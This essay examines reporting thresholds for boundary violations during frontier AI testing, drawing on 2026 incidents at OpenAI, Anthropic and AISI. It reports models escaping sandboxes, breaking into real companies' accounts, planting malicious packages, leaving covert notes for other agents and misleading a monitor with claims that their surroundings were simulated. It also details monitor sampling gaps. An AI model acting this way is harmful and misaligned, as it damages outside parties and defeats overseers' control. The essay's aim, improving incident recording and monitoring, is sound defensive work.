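# Reporting thresholds for boundary violations during frontier AI model testing

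## How frontier models are tested and what counts as a boundary violation

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. Before releasing one, a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic tests what it can do, including things no customer should do with it, like breaking into a company's network. The testers work in closed environments, often with the product's usual filters off. Occasionally the model goes outside the systems, permissions or communication channels the testers meant it to have, for example by reaching the internet when it should have had no connection or by logging in to a stranger's account. This is a boundary violation, even if it causes no harm. A few violations have been break-ins at real companies. It is harder to decide which of the small ones to write down, take to a person in charge, report to a government or publish.

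### What a test looks like

A language model by itself only produces text. Evaluators turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools. A control program reads the model's output, runs the commands in it, returns the results to the model and repeats this until the task ends. In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer among the tools its agents could have.

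The commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep the model's actions away from real systems, while the model runs elsewhere. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers free software for building sandboxes, and AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model may use, and whether it can run code), host (whether it can break out into the underlying machine) and network (what it can contact). A sandbox can be secure on one axis but not on another. OpenAI gave each run its own container, but many tasks need extra software, so the company let containers fetch packages from an internal server instead of the public internet. That server was itself connected to the internet, and the model got out through it.

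An evaluation run is one attempt at one task, from start to finish. Some runs are long. In the incidents that Anthropic later studied in depth, the model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours. A run's transcript records the model's reasoning, its actions and the replies it received. Evaluators can get a score without opening the transcript, but a pass rate alone will not reveal when a software bug has stopped an agent that would otherwise have succeeded. This is one reason AISI increasingly analyses transcripts as well. Transcripts also contain most of the evidence about boundary violations.

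The most important task here is the capture-the-flag challenge. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how evaluators give the model a fictional scenario and tell it that a piece of secret information, the flag, is on another machine on the network. The model has to break into that machine and retrieve the flag by any method it can find. A simulated network built for such exercises is called a cyber range.

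Some of these challenges are extremely hard. OpenAI was running a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym when its models escaped, and no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board during the incident. An agent that has run out of legitimate approaches and still has hours to work will often try illegitimate ones.

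Released models come with classifiers, separate programs that check inputs and outputs and block prohibited uses such as writing malware. Developers turn these off for this test because otherwise it would partly measure the classifiers. They want to know what the underlying model can do so that they can decide how strong the protection must be. A model tested with "reduced safeguards" may still have some restraints. In the July incidents, Anthropic had turned off its classifiers and its usual monitoring, but the models still had their safety training.

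A model's behaviour varies greatly with its setting. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software of its coding product could cut a model's tendency to attack out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym to less than one percent of the baseline. A violation in testing is therefore weak evidence of how the released product will behave. It is much better evidence of whether the sandbox works, and with the other protections off, containment depends heavily on the sandbox.

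### Where the boundary runs

In a hypothetical case, a model is working on a capture-the-flag challenge that its testers meant to run without internet access, but someone has got a network setting wrong. The model gets stuck on unfamiliar software, requests the software's public manual page, reads it and goes back to work. It makes one request, uses no password and changes nothing on anyone's system.

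This is a boundary violation because the model used a channel its testers did not mean it to have, even though that channel was open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates sandbox escapes, in which a model exploits a flaw to reach systems it should not, from misconfigurations, in which the testers left a gap. The distinction matters for repairs and for judging the model, but both kinds of event are boundary violations.

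Limits also apply to more than the network. One covers accounts and credentials. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had used login details exposed on the public internet to enter four accounts on four outside services, two of them only to read. Agents in separate runs are mostly supposed to work alone, but OpenAI's agents broke that limit by leaving notes for one another on the internal package server. Taking control of the server violated another limit, on shared infrastructure. Limits also cover contact with outside parties, who never agreed to be part of a test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that tried to trick a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

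AISI had switched on internet access so that its agents could download tools, so the agents had not escaped from anything. They were authorised to attack only the simulated network. In a separate account of that test, OpenAI (2026) explains that AISI classed two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the range and the task did not require them. The boundary is therefore what the testers authorised, which can be much narrower than what the network settings allow.

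The boundary then depends, awkwardly, on what the testers had in mind. AISI had not told its agents how they could and could not use the open internet. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents stated which systems were in scope. If nobody writes the limit down before a run, somebody has to reconstruct it afterwards, and that person may have a reason to draw it generously. Anthropic now wants every prompt to name the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"). A statement of fact can be wrong, as it was in Anthropic's incidents.

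Agents can use even a clear permission for something it doesn't cover. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) let agents go online to install the software a coding task required, and found that some also looked up solutions. In cyber tests, it also found models fetching walkthroughs and answers for capture-the-flag challenges. CAISI calls this cheating because it spoils the score. If the permission covered only installing software, looking up solutions was also a boundary violation. Similarly, if the invented manual page happened to contain the answer, a single call would both spoil the score and violate a boundary.

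### When breaking out is the assignment

A capability result is the outcome a test was designed to measure, such as whether the model captured the flag. A result can be alarming without being a boundary violation, because the model did what its testers asked in the environment they specified.

Some tests ask the model to escape. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces 18 scenarios in which a model tries to break out of a container. The container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, which still confines a model that gets out of the container. While AISI was developing the test, one model escaped the container by a route the designers had not planned. This was not a violation because leaving the container was the task, but going beyond the virtual machine would have been.

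The same action can be evidence of capability when testers ask for it and a boundary violation when the model does it unasked. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document it published about the model's testing, reports that the model occasionally got around network restrictions during training to download data that let it shortcut its task. Anthropic found attempts in about 0.05% of training episodes and successes in about 0.01%. The model had used the same technique in a separate test of its capability, when Anthropic asked it to find such a bypass.

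The hard case in the same document mixes the two. A simulated user told an earlier version of the model to try to escape a secured sandbox and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model gained broad internet access from a system that should have reached only a few services, and it emailed the researcher. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its escape on several obscure but public websites.

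*Incident 1613* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, covers only the posting. Its editor expressly excludes the escape and the email because the user had requested both. That seems right, but it is less clear whether the user also requested the broad internet access. Anthropic lists that access among the "additional, more concerning actions" that followed the model's success, while the database treats it as part of the task. The instruction was loose enough to support either reading. Under Anthropic's newer guidance, evaluators who ask a model to try to escape should also tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. This would settle the question in advance, because anything the model did after that point would be outside the assignment.

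### Breaches, near misses and precursors

A breach is a boundary violation that has happened, such as a model opening someone's account and reading its contents. A near miss is an event that caused no serious harm but could have done so under slightly different conditions. In AISI's test, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to make a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet. The set-up did not work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. A precursor is an earlier, smaller event that shares a cause or a step with a later serious one. For example, on 8 May 2026 an OpenAI agent that could not complete a spreadsheet tried and failed to reach the internet through the internal package server. Two months later, other agents got out through the same server.

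One event can be a breach, a near miss and a precursor. Testers can recognise a breach on the day, and with some imagination a near miss, but they can identify a precursor only in hindsight. Nobody could have known on 8 May that they were looking at one. The only workable rule is therefore to record the kinds of event that might turn out to be precursors.

Definitions based on harm exclude all of this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines incidents as events involving the use of AI agents that directly or indirectly cause harm, so fetching the manual page would not qualify. The paper also notes that aviation, healthcare and industrial operations track near misses as well as accidents. The fetch is a breach, and arguably a near miss too, since the gap that let out one harmless request could have let out an attack. Whether it is a precursor depends on what happens next.

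### Four thresholds and a duty to warn

People who say that a developer "should have reported" something can mean different things. The recording threshold is the least serious event that someone must log separately. The transcript already contains the call for the manual page, but nobody can count that call or compare it with others until a person or a program has marked it as a violation. Marking takes little effort and may prove useful months later, so this threshold can be very low, and the call for the manual page probably falls above it.

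The escalation threshold is the least serious event that must be reported to people with the power to stop the test. These people have limited time, and too many false alarms lead people to dismiss alarms. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Developers have not settled on one threshold. Anthropic's new classifier for internal tests checks for any unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, so a person would hear about the fetched manual page at once. OpenAI's monitors notify staff of concerning activity, but its round-the-clock alerts to responders are for the most severe cases, such as the violation of a critical security boundary, and might not cover a single fetched page.

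The reporting threshold is the least serious event that a developer must report to a public authority. An authority can compare developers and notice patterns that no single developer can see. It can do very little with a report of a single call to a manual page, though a yearly count of such calls might interest it.

The publication threshold is the least serious event that a developer discloses to the public, either individually or as part of a total. Publication helps others look for the same problem. Anthropic, for example, searched its old tests because OpenAI had gone public. Publication can also expose victims, which is why Anthropic held back most of its transcripts. The manual page would add at most one to a published total. The publication threshold doesn't have to be higher than the reporting threshold, since a developer can publish something that no law requires it to report.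 An authority can also keep a serious report confidential.

The duty to warn an affected party, by contrast, depends less on how bad the event was than on whether someone outside needs to act. OpenAI committed to contacting the owners of the four services directly, while its public update gave only the number of accounts and how the models had used them. The owner of the manual page has nothing to fix, because the site served the page as it would to any visitor. If the page had been behind a login and the model had opened it with a password it found online, the event would still have been one call that read one page. But the account's owner would need to change the password immediately, without waiting for a decision on whether the event belongs in a public report.

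In the summer of 2026, three organisations had to decide in practice what to disclose about a breach, to whom and how soon. OpenAI disclosed its breach on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July and AISI on 4 August.

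## Recording breaches and searching old test logs

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed break-ins dating back to April, which its staff had learned of less than a week earlier. The transcripts had been on file all along, but no person or program had marked them as breaches, so for three months nobody knew there was anything to escalate, report or publish.

The recording threshold therefore limits the other three. Even if a law required developers to report every unauthorised login, a developer that recorded only the damaging ones would report only those. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a news article about the company's later search, similarly says that every duty to report under existing law begins when a company knows about a breach.

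People sometimes discover a serious breach without a log because they notice the damage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on one of Anthropic's regular safety reports, describes one such case. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was not being logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how people found out. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no log to confirm this. If the helper had only read somebody else's files, probably nobody would have known. Detecting minor breaches depends more on logs than detecting major ones does, because minor breaches leave no damage to notice.

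### From an action to a record

A test leaves evidence in more than one record. In the hypothetical case of the manual page, the transcript would contain the tool call that requested the page, and the written reasoning might show whether the model realised it should have been offline. A network log, if the testers keep one, lists the addresses the sandbox contacted and when. It cannot show what the model was trying to do, but it can fill gaps in the transcript. For example, a command to install software may name only the package, while the log shows which server supplied it.

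A second source is also useful because transcripts can be false. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to noze's summary of the findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

Developers produce too many transcripts for people to read, so programs screen them first. A live monitor checks actions as they happen and can stop a run, while an offline monitor checks stored transcripts. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors internal use of its models, and the blogger's commentary lists the sampling rates. One monitor, which has access to both the prompt and the model's response, checked 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic involving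 tool use. A second stage filtered out false alarms and passed about 50 cases a week to human researchers.

Sampling is much better at catching long break-ins than brief ones. If a monitor has an independent 0.2% chance of reading each action, it has a roughly 98% chance (1 − 0.998^1900) of reading at least one in a run of 1,900 actions, about the length of one of Anthropic's incidents. Its chance of reading the single call that fetched the manual page is only 0.2%. In either case, the monitor would still have to recognise that something was wrong.

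Anthropic's monitoring of evaluations was also patchy. It watched some high-risk tests live, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It concedes that its big security effort in the spring overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones.

Flags can also go unrecorded. For eleven months up to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons misuse blocked nothing on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so no flags reached a reviewer. The lapse involved monitoring of people rather than models under test, but it shows why raw transcripts are worth keeping. Anthropic ran a new classifier over the transcripts it had retained and found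 no evidence of concerning misuse, a check that was impossible for the unlogged agent because there were no records to search.

### The July search and the incident it missed

Anthropic staff began searching transcripts of the company's old tests on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. They stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, after seeing signs that models might have reached the internet, and by Friday they had found three incidents. Anthropic said it reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of those runs contained break-ins.

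If two days were enough to find the breaches, they had gone unnoticed mainly because nobody was looking. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi asks whether Anthropic would notice the next breach, given that it noticed none of these until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review. The concern is valid even though the post wrongly treats all 141,006 runs as having had open access, when Anthropic said only that access was possible.

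In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the same company. It was attacking a fictional firm and came across a real one with a nearly identical name. It recognised that the company was real but took it to be part of the exercise. In July Anthropic reported that the model had extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of the company's data in these runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added that the model had deleted a user's account.

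In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. PyPI's automated defences detected the package and removed it in less than an hour, but nobody traced it back to Anthropic's test.

In the sixth case, an internal research model could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and got into one company's application. It eventually concluded that the company was real, and it stopped. No human acted on that conclusion until the July review.

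Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environments, had known that these machines were connected to the internet. The two victims that Anthropic reached before publishing had not noticed the activity either.

The fourth incident, the oldest, happened in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. Anthropic counted seven more attempts to give up during the run. The model also reached the internet and broke into a third party's machine, where it gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it used up its text allowance. The first failed attempt to quit came before the break-in, so a simple rule that alerted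 someone whenever a model failed to quit could have ended the run in time.

Anthropic missed this run in July because it wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. The search passed over a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic was also searching only runs that it believed could have reached the internet, but the break-ins had happened because people were wrong about which tests could. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which was to investigate the incidents independently, so the January break-in came to light about seven months late.

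### What the wider scan left out

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. It already knew of all four incidents when it began this search, although The Next Web's headline suggests that the search found them.

The new search relied much less on beliefs about which tests were offline. It covered all transcripts from the Frontier Red Team, an in-house group that tests for dangerous capabilities, as well as many non-cyber evaluations, training environments and the logs of helper agents. A first pass picked out the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. Anthropic reports that the scan found the four known incidents again and no other cases "of similar or worse severity".

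This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models had not broken into many more companies. Finding all four known cases again is a useful check on the method, but four are too few to show how often it misses others. The result also excludes AISI's incident with Mythos 5, which Anthropic set aside for separate assessment.

The scan is much weaker evidence about minor breaches. A violation inside a private network may involve no public address, so Anthropic's first pass could have missed notes like those that OpenAI's agents left on an internal server. The fetched manual page would probably have reached the second pass, but it was not severe enough to alter the published result.

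Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a month later, describes four kinds of lesser event that would fall below that line. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around a restriction on data, and evaded the limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the break-ins. None of these events would have changed September's result, yet Anthropic thought them important enough to brief the White House and notify every agency involved.

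A smaller search in August had a similar gap. Anthropic ran monitors over recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. It found no case of a model breaking out in tests that used its own sandbox software. It did find "various sandboxing misconfigurations that models made use of", none of which led to the compromise of a system outside the sandbox. The body of the post gives no count, so a reader cannot tell how many runs were affected. It also doesn't define "compromise", so it is unclear what kinds of outside access the finding rules out. A model that read a stranger's public web page, for example, would have compromised nothing. A reader would also need to know how long each misconfiguration lasted and whether any recurred.

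These are the minor events most worth counting, because all four break-ins began when a model used internet access that a misconfiguration had left open.

METR's first search used a similarly high threshold. On 31 August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised more detail. The same post reports that human attackers tried and failed to reach METR's internal data, which METR counted as a near miss. A search for agents that hacked third parties might miss an agent's failed attempt to do so.

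### Misled monitors and dismissed warnings

Good monitoring would reduce the need for these searches. Anthropic tested whether its existing tools would have caught the first three incidents. In the one that worried the company most, its offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions (roughly nineteen, if that figure covers the whole run of nearly 1,900). Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, itself a Claude model, treated this as true. When researchers removed the written reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the flag rate rose to about 50%.

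Removing the reasoning does not work in every case. The monitor would have flagged the internal research model's run, but probably only because that model had noticed the harm it caused and written about it. The monitor did not flag the actions themselves. One could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and record a flag from either pass. That would roughly double the amount of text to read and presumably produce more false alarms.

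The filters on Anthropic's released models were far too sensitive for this job. They flagged more than 40% of the turns in each incident, including many before the model had reached the internet. They are meant to stop cyberattacks, so in a cyber test they flag the assignment itself. The classifier that supervises Anthropic's autonomous coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because the research model's run looked so much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise.

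A monitor needs information about which targets the testers have permitted, because an attack on a permitted machine can look identical to an attack on the wrong one. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to give their monitors the scope of each exercise. Anthropic's new live monitor reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents, which is encouraging, but this was an easy test because the monitor was built in response to those incidents.

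A correct flag is useless if a reviewer dismisses it as a false positive, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did with flawed training environments. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a human had to judge each one the monitors flagged. In April the company froze changes to them for roughly a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including broken tasks and tasks a model could cheat on.

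Those flags concerned training tasks, not breaches. But reviewers of cyber tests are probably more tempted to dismiss flags, because capture-the-flag transcripts are full of alarming behaviour that the test allows. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Keeping every dismissed flag with the reviewer's reason would also help, because someone else could then check a sample.

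### What a record of a minor breach needs

A useful entry can be short. The table fills in the same six fields for the January break-in and for the hypothetical manual page.

| Field | January 2026 break-in | Fetched manual page |
|---|---|---|
| Limit crossed | Network and accounts: the model entered a machine outside the exercise | Network: the model made one request from a test that should have been offline |
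| Access gained | Administrator access, more credentials and one person's personal information; the model changed settings | One public page; no login and no changes |
| Cause | Open internet access, an unreachable target and a quit command that did not work | Open internet access and unfamiliar software |
| Model version | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, without cyber safeguards | Exact version, and which safeguards were off |
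| Environment builder | Irregular | Name of the outside firm or in-house team |
| How found | Anthropic found it in August 2026, after assembling transcripts for METR | For example, a live monitor flagged it the same day |

The two entries share a cause, open internet access, which somebody comparing them would notice at once.

The access field should describe what the model did, without judging how bad it was or what the model intended. Anthropic has changed its view of the models' motives since July, and a plain description doesn't need revising after such a change. Even plain facts are easy to get wrong. The September assessment first stated that the research model had penetrated several neighbouring systems, and Anthropic corrected this to one a day later. Each entry should therefore cite the exact place in the transcript, which the developer must keep.

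"Claude" would be too vague for the model field because Claude models can behave very differently. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 did so in 31%. The name of the environment's builder matters because all four incidents came from one firm's environments, and other developers also used that firm.

How a breach was found is the only one of the six fields that measures how well the monitoring works, though people may be tempted to leave it out because it makes no difference to the victim. It is especially useful if the entry gives the dates of both the event and the discovery. If live monitors catch most of the recorded breaches within hours, the monitoring is probably working. But if many were found months late and partly by luck, as the January one was, there are probably others that nobody has found.

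## Grading how serious a minor breach is

A developer that logs every boundary violation will soon have a long list, and most entries will be about as harmless as the fetched manual page. A simple count can mislead because it can hide a rise in serious violations. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model that did most of the Hugging Face break-in. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly flat over the run, but the rate of more significant ones, such as messages passing on data the agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

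Somebody therefore has to grade the entries, preferably on the day and without knowing how things will turn out.

### Why most test breaches score zero for harm

The obvious way to grade a breach is by harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't is a hazard. The paper's reporting form has five grades of severity: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster.

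Most test breaches fall in the bottom two grades, because the attack fails, or it succeeds and nobody loses anything. The OECD's public monitor of AI news applied the definitions this way in June 2026, in *Anthropic AI Models Implicated in NSA System Breach* (2026). It labelled the use of Anthropic's Mythos model to find security flaws a hazard, because this was a controlled test and no harm had occurred.

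The label follows from the definition, but it barely distinguishes one test breach from another. An agent that tries to plant malicious code in public software gets the same label as one that fetches a manual page, if the manual page counts at all. The grading depends entirely on what the grader can imagine "plausibly" happening next.

Some quiet breaches would score above zero. The OECD's list of harms includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the January run in which a Claude model read one person's private information might well count as an incident, even if that person never notices any effect. But the form would not capture much else about that run. Its 29 criteria include seven mandatory ones, among them the type of harm, but none covers what access the system gained, how many safeguards failed or whether the system disobeyed an instruction. The omission is understandable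 because the form also has to cover discrimination and faulty products.

Scales for loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, also lack detail at the low end. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts outcomes by severity and persistence into three degrees: Deviation, Bounded LoC and Strict LoC. The upper two are for disasters. A test breach that ends within a day and harms nobody is a Deviation at most.

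One remedy is to grade potential harm as well. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats how far a risk has materialised as a separate dimension, and AISI assessed each action in its own incident for potential real-world harm. This is an improvement, but two careful reviewers are much more likely to disagree about what might have happened than about whether the model could change files.

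### Other things to grade

Access is the easiest dimension to grade, because computer systems already define levels of it. A model that reaches a system may gain only the access any visitor has, or it may be able to read private material, change it, or control the machine as an administrator. It also matters who owns the system. Full control of a disposable container that the developer built for the test may be of little concern, while read access to a stranger's mailbox is serious.

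The number of safeguards that failed gives some idea of how close an event came to being more serious. If a model gets through one barrier and stops at the next, the safeguards have partly worked.

A model can also violate an explicit instruction while gaining almost nothing. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed in July. An internal model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service. It spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox to propose a code change publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. This breach deserves a higher grade than the manual page case, unless the prompt in that case also forbade internet access, because testers rely on models to follow instructions when a technical barrier fails. A scale based on harm or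 access would put it near the bottom.

A breach becomes less novel each time it is repeated, but repetition can make it more serious. OpenAI found that an agent first wrote an arbitrary file to the company's internal package server on 20 April 2026. A scale based only on novelty would have graded that file highly and given later ones almost no weight, although the later files became a message board. Counting repetition requires a rule for which events to group together. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to European rules for banks' computer failures, which count related incidents with the same root cause as one. Such a rule stops a developer from splitting a serious problem into ten trivial ones, and keeps ten alerts about the same open port from looking like a crisis.

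Finally, a grade should reflect who noticed the breach and how soon. If the victim had to tell the developer, the developer's monitoring failed.

It seems better to keep these grades separate, and to let one high grade be enough for a closer look, than to combine them into one number. In an average, six reassuring answers would cancel out a serious one, such as the model having had administrator access to a hospital. A combined score can also hide differences between cases. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) illustrates this, although it scores models and not events. It combines a model's misaligned motives, capacity for harm and evasion of monitoring into an overall score, and two models, Qwen3-14B and MiniMax-M2.5, reach comparable scores through markedly different combinations of the three.

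### OpenAI's four outside accounts

OpenAI's update of 28 July 2026 is a good test of how to grade minor breaches, because it describes several from the same incident. While attacking Hugging Face, the models got into four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic to the outside world and another to store data. They only read the other two and did not use them to further the attack. OpenAI also listed public web utilities that the models had used, including sites for pasting code and taking screenshots of web pages, and said that no account or platform had been compromised there.

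In July, OpenAI described all four cases, including the relay, as access through login details exposed on the public internet. The relay in its later technical report, which appears to be the same one, was an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and it needed no login. An agent exploited a flaw in the application, gained full control of the customer's container and used the container as a base for running code inside Hugging Face.

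Modal told Axios that the flaw was in the customer's code and that its own infrastructure was untouched (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). OpenAI also distinguishes between a compromised account and a compromised platform. The distinction is useful because a compromised platform could expose thousands of customers, but for this customer the breach was about as complete as it could be. A grade for access should describe the breach from the standpoint of whoever owns what the model entered, in this case the customer rather than Modal.

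The storage account belonged to a user of a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents kept stolen credentials and attack code there between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents had affected the service's data or systems beyond using the account.

The table grades the four accounts and the utilities. The counts of failed safeguards are a rough reconstruction from OpenAI's two accounts. They exclude the filters that OpenAI had deliberately switched off, since those could not have failed.

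| What the models used | Known harm to the owner | Part in the Hugging Face break-in | Access | Safeguards that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | None beyond unauthorised use | Base for the attack | Administrator, within one customer's container | Three: network isolation, monitoring, the application's own security |
| Storage account | None beyond unauthorised use | Held stolen credentials and attack code | Write | Three: network isolation, monitoring, secrecy of the login details |
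| Two read-only accounts | None reported | None | Read | Three: network isolation, monitoring, secrecy of the login details |
| Public web utilities | None reported | Carried some requests and data | None beyond ordinary public use | Two: network isolation, monitoring |

Judged only by harm to the owner, all the rows tie at or near zero. The OECD's definition also covers indirect harm, which moves the relay and the storage account to the top because they helped the models break into Hugging Face. The web utilities then rank above the two read-only accounts. The models used a public screenshot service while retrieving Hugging Face's credentials, so the service played a part in a serious attack even though its own security had not failed.

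Grading by access reverses those two rows. The relay comes first, then the storage account, the read-only accounts and the utilities. This order is probably the most useful for deciding which owner to call first. The owners of all four accounts need to change a password or fix a flaw, while the operators of the utilities may have nothing to fix.

The rows barely differ on safeguards. To reach any outside service, the models had to get past the network isolation, and no monitor stopped them in time. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on 19 July, ten days after the agents took over the relay. These failures are a good reason to stop the test because they expose problems in OpenAI's test environment, but they reveal little about any particular victim, so they are a poor way to rank the people who need a warning.

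The accounts that the models only read may deserve a higher grade than "read" suggests. OpenAI's update describes how the models used them but not what the login details would have allowed. If those details permitted only reading, one safeguard was still working, but if they also permitted changes, only the model's behavior kept the data intact. A record should therefore state both what access the model obtained and how it used that access. The grade should also reflect what the account contained. The storage account's login details were for a public repository, so reading it may have revealed nothing, whereas the accounts that were only read could have held private files. If they did, those two breaches would have exposed the most private information, although they look the mildest.

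OpenAI also mentioned "a few accounts" that its models had entered during other evaluations. Outsiders cannot grade the seriousness of these breaches because the update does not include the exact number of accounts or describe what the models did with them.

### Nineteen actions, ten runs or one incident

The day OpenAI published its update, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped all runs of a cyber evaluation and isolated the machines. AISI later reviewed 122 runs involving seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

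In the most serious sequence, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to vouch for its code, but a human maintainer refused the change. The agent also sent messages and files to real people, hid instructions where it thought other AI coding tools might read and follow them, and left notes for other agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

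AISI knows of no real-world harm. One member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. The agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. If the person had been less careful, the agent would have had access to an ordinary computer.

How AISI arrived at 19 matters to anyone who wants to set a threshold by number. The technical report, as Willison quotes it, refers to "19 instances where AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet". AISI's summary calls them distinct actions beyond the scope of the test. Neither description defines where one action ends and the next begins. The diagram shows emails to two maintainers and five file transfers. *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, from the security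 newsletter Risky Bulletin, lists emailing malware to two individuals as a single item, though another reviewer could have counted each message separately.

AISI warns that the 19 were not separate incidents, because most came from one sustained effort by one agent. The AI Incident Database lists the whole case as one incident. All three figures are defensible, but under a rule such as "report to the regulator after five unsanctioned actions", the choice of figure would determine whether the developer had to report.

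Runs are probably the best unit for comparing models, because each has a clear start and end. AISI found two unsanctioned actions in one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (about 3%), 17 in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%), and none in the other five models' 44 runs. These are small numbers from one unusual set-up, and AISI cautions that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. Still, the share of runs is more informative about Mythos 5 than the number of actions. For deciding whether to report, the rule that joins events with the same root cause seems right. Under that rule, the case would count as one event, with its size given as ten runs and 19 actions.

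The case also shows that counting failed safeguards rewards testers for having fewer safeguards and vaguer prompts. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and set no explicit limits on its use, so no agent escaped a sandbox or disobeyed an instruction. Its incident would therefore score lower on both dimensions than one in which a model bypassed a firewall, against instructions, to read a manual page.

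It would be better to grade a breach by what still stood between it and serious harm. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. This test also distinguishes OpenAI's relay from Modal, the platform beneath it, because Modal's isolation of its customers held even after one customer's container was compromised.

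### How published scales would grade the AISI case

The AISI incident caused no known harm, so it is a hazard or a serious hazard on the OECD's scale and at most a Deviation in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. IST's scale goes higher, but it is hard to apply.

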